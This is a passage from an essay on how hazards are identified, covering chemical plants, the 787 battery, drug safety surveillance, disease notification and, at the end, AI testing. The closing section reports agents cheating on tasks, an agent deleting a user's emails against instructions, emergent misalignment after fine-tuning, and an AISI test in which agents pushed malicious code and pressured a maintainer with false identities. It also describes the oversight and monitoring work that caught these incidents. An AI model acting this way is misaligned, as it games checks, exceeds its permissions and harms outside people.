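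Both sets of figures have limits. The CSB's count includes incidents from before 1992, when the rule did not exist, so it cannot show whether covering a chemical makes accidents with it rarer. The 37 incidents with known causes are those that somebody investigated and reported, which probably makes them unusual. Plants whose analysis caught the reaction also do not appear in a collection of accidents. One partial success became known only because of a later explosion. EHS Today's *Investigators Present Final Report On First Chemical Corp. Explosion* quotes the CSB's lead investigator as saying that the company learned in 1996, from a safety analysis of one unit, that a chemical it used was unstable. The company did not apply this finding to a similar unit, which later exploded.

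More than 90 per cent of the 167 incidents in the study involved reactions that anyone in the industry could have looked up, and only one of the 37 investigated incidents involved a previously unknown hazard. The study is therefore good evidence that an open procedure does not ensure that people read what others have written, but it provides very little evidence about whether such a procedure can find something new. Companies had tools that might have helped, but five of the nine that the CSB surveyed considered software for predicting reactions "not valuable". One company it visited had a database of more than 60,000 reactivity tests, and companies generally did not share such results, partly because they feared lawsuits and giving away trade secrets.

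The CSB proposed keeping the open procedure but naming more things for it to cover. It wanted OSHA to extend the rule to dangerous combinations of chemicals and process conditions, perhaps using criteria such as how much heat a reaction gives off, and to require every hazard analysis to examine reactions explicitly. It suggested that teams consider how fast a mixture produces heat and gas, the highest safe temperature, the effect of contaminants and the consequences of a runaway. A team at T2 that had to write down the highest safe temperature would have discovered that it did not know it. These prompts don't refer to particular chemicals, so they would not go out of date as the 1975 ratings did.

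Industry groups had already told OSHA in 1996 that widening the rule would cost a lot and achieve little. When the CSB reported on T2 in 2009, neither regulator had fully carried out its recommendations. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, killed at least 14 people. According to the CSB's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management*, the board responded in part by recommending that OSHA add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to its list, and adding this known hazard was worthwhile even though the list was imperfect.

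### The Boeing 787 battery

With the Boeing 787, the regulator named a hazard years in advance and the manufacturer then misjudged it. In 2004 Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the new airliner would use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA expected it to be the first large airliner with permanently installed rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, and decided that its existing rules did not cover them well enough. In a March 2006 paper, the FAA noted that makers of phones and electric vehicles had experienced problems with overcharging and flammable contents. It also noted that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures that lead to "thermal runaway", in which heat causes reactions that produce more heat. In 2007 it issued nine special conditions that the 787's batteries had to meet.

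The FAA had thus done what supporters of lists ask for. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), describes Boeing's subsequent safety assessment of September 2009, which included an FMEA and a separate study of how losing each function would affect the aircraft. The assessment named "battery vents smoke/fire" as a hazard and rated it catastrophic, the most serious category. It also recognized that a short circuit inside a cell could make the battery release gas. But it listed overcharging as the only cause of fire, and Boeing put its strictest protection there, aiming for less than one overcharge in a billion flight hours.

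In its safety assessment of the 787 battery, Boeing assumed that a short circuit would affect only one cell and would not start a fire. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), Boeing gave no engineering justification for this and did not consider what would happen if it was wrong. Some evidence already existed. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire at a supplier's building, and investigators suspected that an internal short circuit had been followed by the overcharging of at least one other cell. In July 2009, two months before the date of the assessment, another battery leaked during a test, most likely after a short circuit in one cell. Because the thermal runaway apparently stayed in that cell, this could easily have looked like support for the assumption.

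In January 2013 cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. One cell of a battery had short-circuited, and the heat had spread to the other seven. Nine days later a battery failed on another 787 over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Boeing had estimated that a cell would release gas about once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had two such events in fewer than 52,000. If the estimate had been right and the failures independent, the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 74,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

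NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. Naming the hazard had led to attention, rules, tests and a numerical estimate, which supporters of lists rightly value, but none of these corrected the assumption about how a fire could start. The battery's maker had not tested it under the harshest conditions it could meet in service, and the battery it tested differed from the final design. As with the open-air gas explosion, experts had considered this hazard and set it aside on weak evidence. The report also asks for better guidance on how manufacturers should justify the key assumptions in a safety assessment, and that guidance would apply to any hazard, named or not.

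In the repair, Boeing changed the battery and also put it inside a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure protects passengers from a battery fire whatever starts it, including causes that Boeing's engineers have still not thought of.

### What an AI model would have to supply

A HAZOP team looks for deviations from how a system should work, so it needs a written description of that. The shop has one for its customer-service chatbot, which should look up a refund and tell the customer whether the shop has issued it. A team could apply the guide words "no" to the lookup and "other than" to the answer, and would probably write down within an hour that the chatbot might report refunds that did not exist.

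Guidewords are harder to apply to the companion chatbot, because the deviations depend on how the company described its intended use. If the intended use is half an hour of conversation a day, "more" leads to Maria's long evenings. If it is only that people enjoy talking to the product, those evenings aren't a deviation under any guideword. The method is harder still for the developer of a general-purpose model, because its customers decide what the model is for. The developer can describe intended behaviour in broad terms, such as honesty or staying within the permissions a user has given, and use guidewords to derive deviations from these. But "less honest" is a much vaguer deviation than "no cooling water", and it could begin almost anywhere in the system.

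The team also needs people who can predict the consequences. T2's chemist could have found out what happens at 200 degrees by heating a small sample. AI developers can run experiments too, and more cheaply than a chemical company can, for example by having a simulated user talk to a chatbot for the equivalent of eight months. Such a test would show whether the chatbot keeps encouraging the user to stay at home, but not whether a real person would stop going out, which is what the team would need to know.

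The people who know an AI model and the people who know how it is used also often work for different companies. A business that builds a tutor or a companion on another company's model knows its customers but may never have seen the developer's odd test results, just as the team in Paterson had never seen the research from England, even though Morton owned both offices. Someone from the developer would have to attend the business's hazard study, or the developer would have to hand over its unexplained results along with the successful ones. But developers have the same reasons to keep those results private as the chemical companies had to keep their reactivity tests private.

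## What surveillance found once medicines and diseases were spreading

Drug companies test new medicines on people, usually a few thousand, because they have no drawings of the human body to check node by node. If a medicine seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including anyone it harms, and a single case would look like bad luck. Regulators accept that some hazards will therefore be found only after a medicine is on sale. Since the 1960s they have built a very large system for detecting harm that nobody predicted, and public health authorities have tried something similar for new diseases.

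### Thalidomide and the yellow card

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. The drug damaged some 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the drug to the defects. Such limb defects are so rare that a few cases were enough to make a doctor look for a cause. But a doctor who had seen only one case had nowhere to report it and no way to learn of others.

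Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in the mid-1960s. According to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, a review of national systems, the chairman of the new Committee on the Safety of Medicines asked doctors and dentists to report any unexpected reaction. They were given no list of reactions to look for and did not have to prove that the medicine was to blame. This is called spontaneous reporting, because the doctor decides when there is something to report. Patients can now report reactions too, and drug companies are required to. *The impact of oral and systemic medications on the eye* reports that 153 countries have national reporting centres.

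The FDA, the American regulator of food and medicines, has been handling about 6 million reports a year on all its products. In March 2026 it began moving them from seven databases into one. Nobody can read that many reports and remember which ones resemble each other, so regulators use software to pick out combinations to examine more closely.

### A ratio that needs no theory

The reports do not show how many people took each medicine or how many of them stayed well, so nobody can calculate a risk from them. Analysts compare proportions instead. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the method on Yellow Card data. Suppose a database holds these reports:

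| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 200) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 0.06 / 0.01 = 6.

The share of reports that involve liver failure is six times as large for the new drug as for other drugs. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is little help in estimating any one patient's risk.

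Evans and colleagues set three minimum conditions for an alert: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more for slightly under 5 per cent of unrelated pairs, and the value in the example is about 50. A study in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue instead required three reports and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio that lies entirely above 1. The new drug would trigger that alert too, since its interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.4. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a 2026 study of antibiotics, still applies Evans's thresholds, but adds a correction for the number of pairs tested, because testing a very large number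 of pairs would otherwise produce many false alerts.

The software can run this calculation for every pair of drug and reaction in the database, so analysts don't need a theory of how a drug might harm the liver. A doctor still has to suspect the medicine enough to fill in a form, but a mild suspicion about one patient is sufficient. Of the procedures examined so far, this comes closest to a search that is open in practice as well as in principle.

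The ratio also remains fairly reliable when reports are missing. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* cites an estimate that doctors and patients in Britain report only about 10 per cent of serious reactions. If they underreport all drugs and reactions equally, both proportions in the formula stay the same. The delay is a bigger problem, because at that rate about 30 patients have been injured by the time there are three reports.

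In practice, people underreport some reactions more than others. They report more after a newspaper story, and *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial from October 2026, warns that the estimates reflect reporting habits as much as the drug. Heavy reporting of a reaction to an older drug can also hide the same reaction to a new one. If the database gained 5,000 reports of liver failure from one old medicine, liver failure would make up 5.7 per cent of the comparison group's reports. The new drug's ratio would fall from 6 to about 1.05 although the drug had not changed, and an analyst would have to exclude the old medicine to see the problem again.

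Increases in common illnesses are even harder to detect. A drug that raised the number of heart attacks among elderly patients by a third would injure many people, but their doctors expect heart attacks and would rarely blame the drug. Even full reporting would probably leave the ratio below 2. To detect this kind of harm, regulators need to compare groups of similar patients. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* describes two examples, the warnings about heart problems with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and about suicidal thoughts with antidepressants. Both came from pooling trial results.

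### What the alerts turned out to be

Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to 15 new drugs that had attracted many reports and got 481 alerts for 1996 to 1998. Seventy per cent were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13 per cent probably came from the illness the drug was treating. The other 17 per cent, about 82 alerts, needed further evaluation and might include something new.

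Recent European figures show a steeper drop. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, and its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 validated by the agency and 27 by national regulators. The agency's 33 were fewer than 3 in 100 of the potential signals its staff had reviewed. According to a summary by NIHS, a Japanese government institute, 32 of the 71 signals that the committee assessed in 2024 led to changes in the official information about a medicine.

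*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) covers 603 potential signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the FDA had settled 413 of them, and 78 per cent of those had led to regulatory action, usually a change to the label. The FDA published only about 48 potential signals a year, so its staff had presumably discarded most of the weak ones first, which would make the American figures look far better by comparison. Both sets of figures suggest that software produces far more alerts than discoveries, and that people then do most of the sorting.

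Regulatory action does not prove that an alert was right, either. The same study found relevant published research for 57 of the settled signals from 2014 and 2015, and that research supported the FDA's decision in only 17 cases. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that there is no accepted standard for deciding whether a signal was a real risk or a false alarm, so nobody can give an exact false-alarm rate.

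Regulators do rely on the reports. About 85 per cent of the signals that the EU committee assessed in 2025 drew on the database. Spontaneous reports contributed to the evidence for roughly two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 and a little over half of the safety changes to American labels in 2010. These shares include every case in which reports were part of the evidence, so reports probably gave the first warning in a smaller share.

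### Years between sale and warning

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to Fricker's report for the cancer news service ecancer, 30.8 per cent of the medicines had been withdrawn, had received a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or had prompted a public safety notice within ten years of approval. The median time to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

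The proportion is higher for cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the cancer study also counted ordinary new warnings, which made up most of its total. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning.

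*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers the slowest cases. For medicines launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to the first published report of the reaction, and three years from that report to the first withdrawal in any country. With older medicines included, the medians were eight and six years. Doctors' case reports were the best evidence available for 71 per cent of all the withdrawals, but for only 35 per cent of withdrawals of medicines launched from 2000 onwards.

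Quicker reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals. Countries also reached different decisions about the same drugs. Of the 462 medicines, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. The delays appear to have shortened over the decades, partly because the review excludes slow withdrawals of newer drugs. It could include a drug launched in 2005, for example, only if some country had withdrawn it by 2014.

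These delays reflect both late recognition and slow action. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* separates the two for one class of drugs. Of 19 boxed warnings added after approval, 14 followed a milder FDA warning, typically by more than three and a half years. In those cases the FDA already knew about the reaction, so better detection would have changed little.

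### Practolol and the missing name

The ratio can compare only reactions that already have a name. When a report arrives, somebody translates the doctor's words into terms from a standard medical dictionary, and the software counts those terms. Nobody has to specify in advance which drug goes with which reaction, but every reaction has to be in the dictionary.

Practolol, a heart drug that the British company ICI introduced in 1970, caused a disease that was not on anyone's list of risks. Some patients developed dry, painful eyes, and a few went blind. Others had a scaly rash, or scarring inside the abdomen that blocked the bowel. Each complaint also has ordinary causes, and patients saw different specialists for each, so an eye doctor had no particular reason to think about a rash, or a surgeon about eyes. In 1975 Peter Wright, an eye specialist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, described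 the eye and skin damage as a single syndrome and connected it to the drug. The company restricted practolol that year, after patients had been taking it for about five years. Other doctors then recognised the syndrome in their past patients.

Regulators did not have the ratio in 1975, but it would have had the same problem. Suppose eight patients have the syndrome, and their doctors report two cases as dry eye, two as conjunctivitis, two as psoriasis and two as a blocked bowel. No term reaches the minimum of three cases, so the software raises no alert. Once the syndrome has a name, all eight reports can be grouped under it, and the software raises an alert immediately. Lowering the minimum would not solve this, because the software would also flag every pair of reports that matched by chance.

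A milder version of the problem persists. *Active surveillance of visual impairment due to adverse drug reactions* explains that the British scheme classifies eye reactions by medical condition, so nobody can use it to count the people a medicine has blinded. Even harms that have names can go unreported. *Visual Impairment Owing to Adverse Drug Reaction* found that doctors had reported only one of seven cases of permanent sight loss that they suspected were caused by ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug well known to harm the eyes.

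Spontaneous reporting is therefore good at discovering that a known drug causes a known kind of harm nobody had connected with it. This is most of what a drug regulator needs. When the kind of harm is itself new, the reports become useful only after a clinician has considered patients' symptoms as a whole and recognized that they belong together.

### From three diseases to four questions

The International Health Regulations are a treaty under which countries warn each other about outbreaks. By the 1980s it required them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002, the treaty did not oblige China to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). SARS killed nearly 800 people, and in 2005 governments agreed on a new version that covers health threats of any kind, including chemical leaks and illnesses with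 no known cause.

Under the new rules, a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify the WHO if necessary, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains. Officials work through four questions:

1. Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
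4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. If hospital staff start dying of a pneumonia that no laboratory can identify, the first two answers are yes, so the country must notify even if nobody knows what the disease is.

The treaty also has a list of diseases. Countries must always report smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS and human cases of a new type of influenza, without first working through the four questions. This avoids an argument when a report is urgent, because one paralysed child might not seem "serious" to an official worried about tourism. Cholera, plague and yellow fever moved to a second list, of diseases for which countries must always work through the questions. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice for AI, which also combines a search with a short list, the treaty imposes the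 same duty for an unnamed event as for a named one.

### How well countries used the questions

For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent descriptions of ten invented events to the national offices responsible for notification, and 142 countries replied. The events included arsenic in drinking water, a bacterium that no antibiotic could kill and a batch of contaminated wheat. A panel of seven experts judged the same events.

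The panel thought five of the events required notification, and a median of 82 per cent of countries agreed. It thought four did not, and countries split almost evenly on those. The panel's experts disagreed about the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals. Sixty-four per cent of countries broke the rule at least once by deciding against the result their own answers produced. Most officials called the resistant bacterium serious, but they disagreed about whether the word "unusual" applied, given that antibiotic resistance has been growing for decades.

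Most officials would have reported much the same events without the procedure's questions. Officials judged that the regulations required notification in 66 per cent of assessments, and they personally favoured it in 62 per cent.

For *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), an investigator applied the four questions to 175 real outbreaks and other disease events, 70 of which involved a new pathogen, using only what people had known at the time. Three experts then judged which events had turned out to matter internationally. Using the questions, the investigator flagged 44 of the 46 events that mattered and 80 of the 129 that did not, so a little over a third of the notifications would have been worthwhile. That many false alarms are worth accepting to catch nearly all the important events, as long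 as countries report few events. The investigator recognised some famous diseases, which may have improved the results.

Both studies began with an event that somebody had already noticed and described. They therefore test whether officials would pass on a recognised problem, the third of the four stages set out at the start, but not whether doctors would recognise one. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information".

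*Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), a survey of 133 of these offices, provides part of the explanation. Ninety-five per cent found the four questions useful, but only 10 per cent rated local authorities' awareness of them as good or excellent, and most outbreaks begin at the local level. Forty per cent needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before they could notify the WHO, and more than a quarter worried that early contact with the WHO would attract needless media attention. The offices were assessing themselves, so the true position may be worse.

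### China's search for a pneumonia without a name

After SARS, China also built a system to catch the next unknown disease. From 2004, every hospital and clinic had to report any patient with an unexplained illness who had a fever, signs of pneumonia on a chest X-ray, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. The definition doesn't specify a virus, so a patient with a new infection could meet it.

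Xiang, Havers and colleagues (2013), in *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China*, found that doctors across the country reported 1,016 patients in just over nine years, usually fewer than ten a month. Yet 442 patients in six hospitals met the definition in a single year. Reports rose only during outbreaks that were already in the news.

The laboratories also reduced the open definition to a list, because they had to test each sample for SARS and for H5N1, a bird flu. If both tests were negative and there was no other diagnosis, officials recorded a "disease of other unknown cause" and closed the case, unless it was linked to another one. Seventy-six per cent of the patients with a recorded outcome never received a clear diagnosis. The system found 39 of China's 43 known human cases of H5N1, so it worked reasonably well for a disease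 that people were looking for. It later helped detect human infections with several other bird flu viruses.

Doctors had little reason to take part. A doctor who reported a patient had to isolate them, collect samples, help investigators and prepare papers for expert committees at three levels of government. In return, the doctor learned only whether the patient had SARS or H5N1. When a new bird flu, H7N9, appeared in 2013, the authorities dropped the committees, and doctors reported 1,118 patients in five weeks, more than in the previous nine years. Ninety per cent of these reports came from provinces where H7N9 had already turned up. The extra reports soon strained the laboratories, and officials brought the committees back.

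*Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes daily checks at two hospitals in Anhui province over three months in 2016. The researchers found 335 patients who met the definition, and the hospitals had reported none of them to the national system. In 76 per cent of the interviews about these patients, the doctor did not know the system existed. The last national training was in 2008.

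One doctor did almost everything right when a patient with severe lung failure did not respond to treatment. The doctor told a supervisor, and the case went up through the hospital's committee to the local disease-control office, which tested for influenza. Because the result was negative, nobody reported the patient to the national system for unexplained pneumonia, even though the cause was still unknown.

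Better training alone would not have fixed this. If every Chinese hospital had reported every patient who met the definition, the laboratories would have received hundreds of thousands of cases a year, more than they could have handled, because a definition broad enough to include any new lung infection also includes a great deal of ordinary pneumonia. *Bacterial Etiologies of Five Core Syndromes* notes that the national system covered only 39 known diseases and unexplained pneumonia, so a new disease that began with paralysis or vomiting would have had no category.

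### December 2019

On 26 December 2019 an elderly couple with pneumonia came to see Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist at a hospital in Wuhan who had worked through the SARS outbreak. Their lung scans looked alike and did not look like ordinary pneumonia. Zhang persuaded their son, who felt well, to have a scan too, and it showed the same changes. The hospital told the district disease-control office on 27 December and found four more patients within two days.

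A commercial laboratory had meanwhile found genetic material from a SARS-like coronavirus in a patient at another Wuhan hospital. On 30 December Li Wenliang, an eye doctor there, warned former classmates in a private chat, and the police reprimanded him for it on 3 January. Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases on 31 December. The WHO learned of them that day from the commission's website. It asked Chinese officials for details, which they sent on 3 January.

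Chinese officials have credited the pneumonia system with the discovery, because investigators used its definition to look for more patients. By most accounts, though, the first warnings went directly to local offices, and hospitals did not at first enter patients in the national system, which would have alerted Beijing. The son would not have met the definition because he had no fever, and his parents would have met it only after antibiotics had failed for several days.

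The system's rule about linked cases is a much better match for what Zhang did. It called for a proper investigation when two or more patients were connected, even if tests for known viruses were negative. But somebody had to look for the connection first, and doctors seldom did. In the Anhui hospitals, 19 per cent of patients told interviewers they had been in close contact with someone who had a similar illness, while doctors had noted such contact in about 3 per cent of the medical records. Zhang found a cluster by scanning a man who felt well, and no written procedure required that scan.

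By the four-stage test, clinicians and a laboratory recognised the hazard within days of the couple's visit, and escalation partly followed the rules and partly bypassed them. Few patients were known at that point. But the infection had been spreading since at least early December, and an open definition that hospitals actually used might have drawn attention to an earlier group of patients.

### What a product already in use would need

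Doctors make good observers because they see many patients, can compare them and do not work for the drug's manufacturer. Few people are as well placed to observe users of the companion chatbot. Maria's brother knows one woman who has stopped going out. A family doctor might know three, but would have to ask each of them what they do in the evenings to learn about the chatbot. Somebody would have to give doctors or social workers a reason to ask, much as the letter to British doctors did in the 1960s.

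The company also lacks a comparison group. Suppose it receives 400 complaints in a year and 20 mention a relative who has become isolated. The company can't tell whether 5 per cent is a lot. If only 0.5 per cent of complaints about other apps mentioned isolation, the ratio would be 10, a clear alert, but its competitors hold those figures. A shared AI incident database could supply them only if it collected ordinary complaints from many products and sorted them under the same terms, including one for isolation.

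A duty to report unexplained cases works only if somebody also has a duty to keep looking when the usual explanations fail. China required the reporting but mostly did not require anyone to keep looking. The Anhui figures suggest that cases also need to be filtered, and filtering by severity or by links between cases seems better than testing for known causes. At the chatbot company, someone would need the time to read every serious complaint that fits no category, and the authority to telephone the family.

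These methods detect a hazard only after it has harmed some people. That may be tolerable for a rare rash, even if 30 patients are injured and only three of them are reported. But if the number of people with an infection doubles every week, waiting three weeks for clearance will multiply it by eight. Software can spread harm faster than a medicine or an infection, because a company can send a faulty update to every user on the same afternoon, whereas doctors prescribe a new medicine to one patient at a time.

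## What tests and audits of AI models have turned up

AI developers test their models before release to find problems before users do. They publish many of the results, but judging a search also requires knowing how each problem was found. A team that tests for deception and finds it has shown that its list of risks works. But a team may also come across deception by chance while testing programming skill, and another team might have missed it. Other discoveries have come from open-ended testing, and at least one came from research on a different subject.

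### Abilities that nobody predicted

The first surprises were new abilities. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text. They can forecast fairly well how its average error will shrink as they make it larger, but it has been much harder to forecast what the larger model will be able to do. People who tried GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, found that it could write short working programs, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it to program.

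In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the jump came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability p then scores p¹⁰. At p = 0.5 it scores about 0.1 per cent, at 0.8 about 11 per cent, and at 0.95 about 60 per cent. So even if the model's skill grows steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A test that gave marks for each correct symbol would have shown the ability developing before the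 jump.

Researchers have since predicted some jumps. In 2024 Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task and used the results to predict whether models built with up to four times as much computing power could do it. Many researchers now think most abilities grow fairly smoothly, but it is still hard to say when one will become useful or dangerous. The sharp jump can also matter in practice. An attack on a power grid may need every step to work, so a model may not help an attacker much until it gets nearly all of them right.

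These forecasts all start from a test for the ability in question. A finer score for addition, for example, gives early warning only about addition. Such forecasts are useful to a company with a list of dangerous abilities, but they don't warn of an ability that nobody thought to test.

### Cheating in tests of skill

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has collected 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 of the 44 came from METR's own tests of whether agents could complete hard tasks. METR found more than 100 solutions in these tests that involved cheating. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that agents cheated in 16 per cent of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks.

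These tests were meant to measure something else. To find the cheating, somebody had to check how the agents had passed, because a solution that cheats can still get a passing score. But cheating was already a known hazard. In 2016 OpenAI had described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead went round in circles collecting points. METR's tests showed that the problem still occurred in much more capable systems, and roughly how common it was.

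Another 24 incidents came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use. Twenty-one were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a new model, and three were in an OpenAI blog post. The last two in the catalogue came from companies that asked METR not to name them. Nearly half of all the incidents therefore come from Anthropic, including 13 from the system card for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more than others, because the count depends on how much each company discloses.

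METR also kept only those of its cheating solutions that looked most interesting in a quick review. It excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and public incidents that the source did not describe in enough detail. Above all, the catalogue cannot include incidents that nobody caught, or that a company caught and did not disclose. METR says it "cannot rule out the existence of much more severe incidents" of this kind. It adds that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in the catalogue, but this is only mildly reassuring because an incident that left no trace is unlikely to have been included.

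The catalogue came from a wider assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR discloses in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that any of the companies could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and that all of them could remove information about themselves. It also discloses that it held back some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. Without such terms there might have been no report, but if the report mentions no incident of some type, that is only weak evidence that none happened.

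METR grades each incident on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. These criteria suit an agent that disobeys. Maria's companion chatbot did nothing against her wishes on any evening, so its effect on her would not qualify as an incident.

Records from ordinary use can have the same slant. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a dataset of AI misbehaviour outside the laboratory, involving systems from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and X. In one case, an agent deleted and archived many emails without the user's consent, then admitted that it had broken explicit instructions. Users notice missing emails and know at once what to blame, but few would notice as readily that they had stopped seeing their friends.

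### A discovery from unrelated research

In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues came upon a new hazard while studying whether models can describe their own habits. They had trained models to write insecure code for the study, and noticed that these models gave odd answers when asked about their values. They followed this up in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

The experiment used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some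 of the misaligned answers recommended that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice.

In another version of the experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class they were teaching. The code was the same, but the model trained on it did not become misaligned. The misalignment therefore seems to have come from the apparent intention behind the code, which a company checking its training data for bad code might not think to consider.

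Before publishing, the team showed other AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results very surprising. This is unusually good evidence that nobody had named the hazard, because it shows what informed people expected before they knew the results. If a company had asked those experts about its coding assistant, they would probably have warned it about insecure code, but not that the assistant might talk about enslaving humanity.

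Other groups soon produced the same effect with much smaller models, and with bad medical advice instead of bad code. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became misaligned in other ways. That result matters most for companies, because a developer is unlikely to train a model on insecure code deliberately but may well reward cheating by accident.

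Once researchers had described the effect, they could begin to predict it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in a model before fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A developer could perhaps use this method to choose test questions, but only because Betley's team had already noticed the odd answers.

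### The UK AI Security Institute's hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also found misbehaviour while testing for skill. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to see the most the models could do.

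According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

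This went on from 25 to 28 July without the evaluation team noticing. The institute's security staff then saw unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour, the institute found the malicious code, stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. An outsider had also become suspicious of the code and examined it in a secure environment.

The institute's general security monitoring therefore worked even though the test itself had no checks. Like the ratio that drug regulators use, it did not depend on a theory of what might go wrong, because staff would have investigated that traffic whether a model, an intruder or a colleague had caused it. But it can only detect hazards that produce suspicious traffic, so an agent that gave real people bad advice through an ordinary website might not have set off the alarm.

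The institute admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary. Mistakes in some task descriptions made the challenge look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. Like Boeing's engineers with the 787 battery, the institute relied on an assumption that nobody had tested under the relevant conditions.

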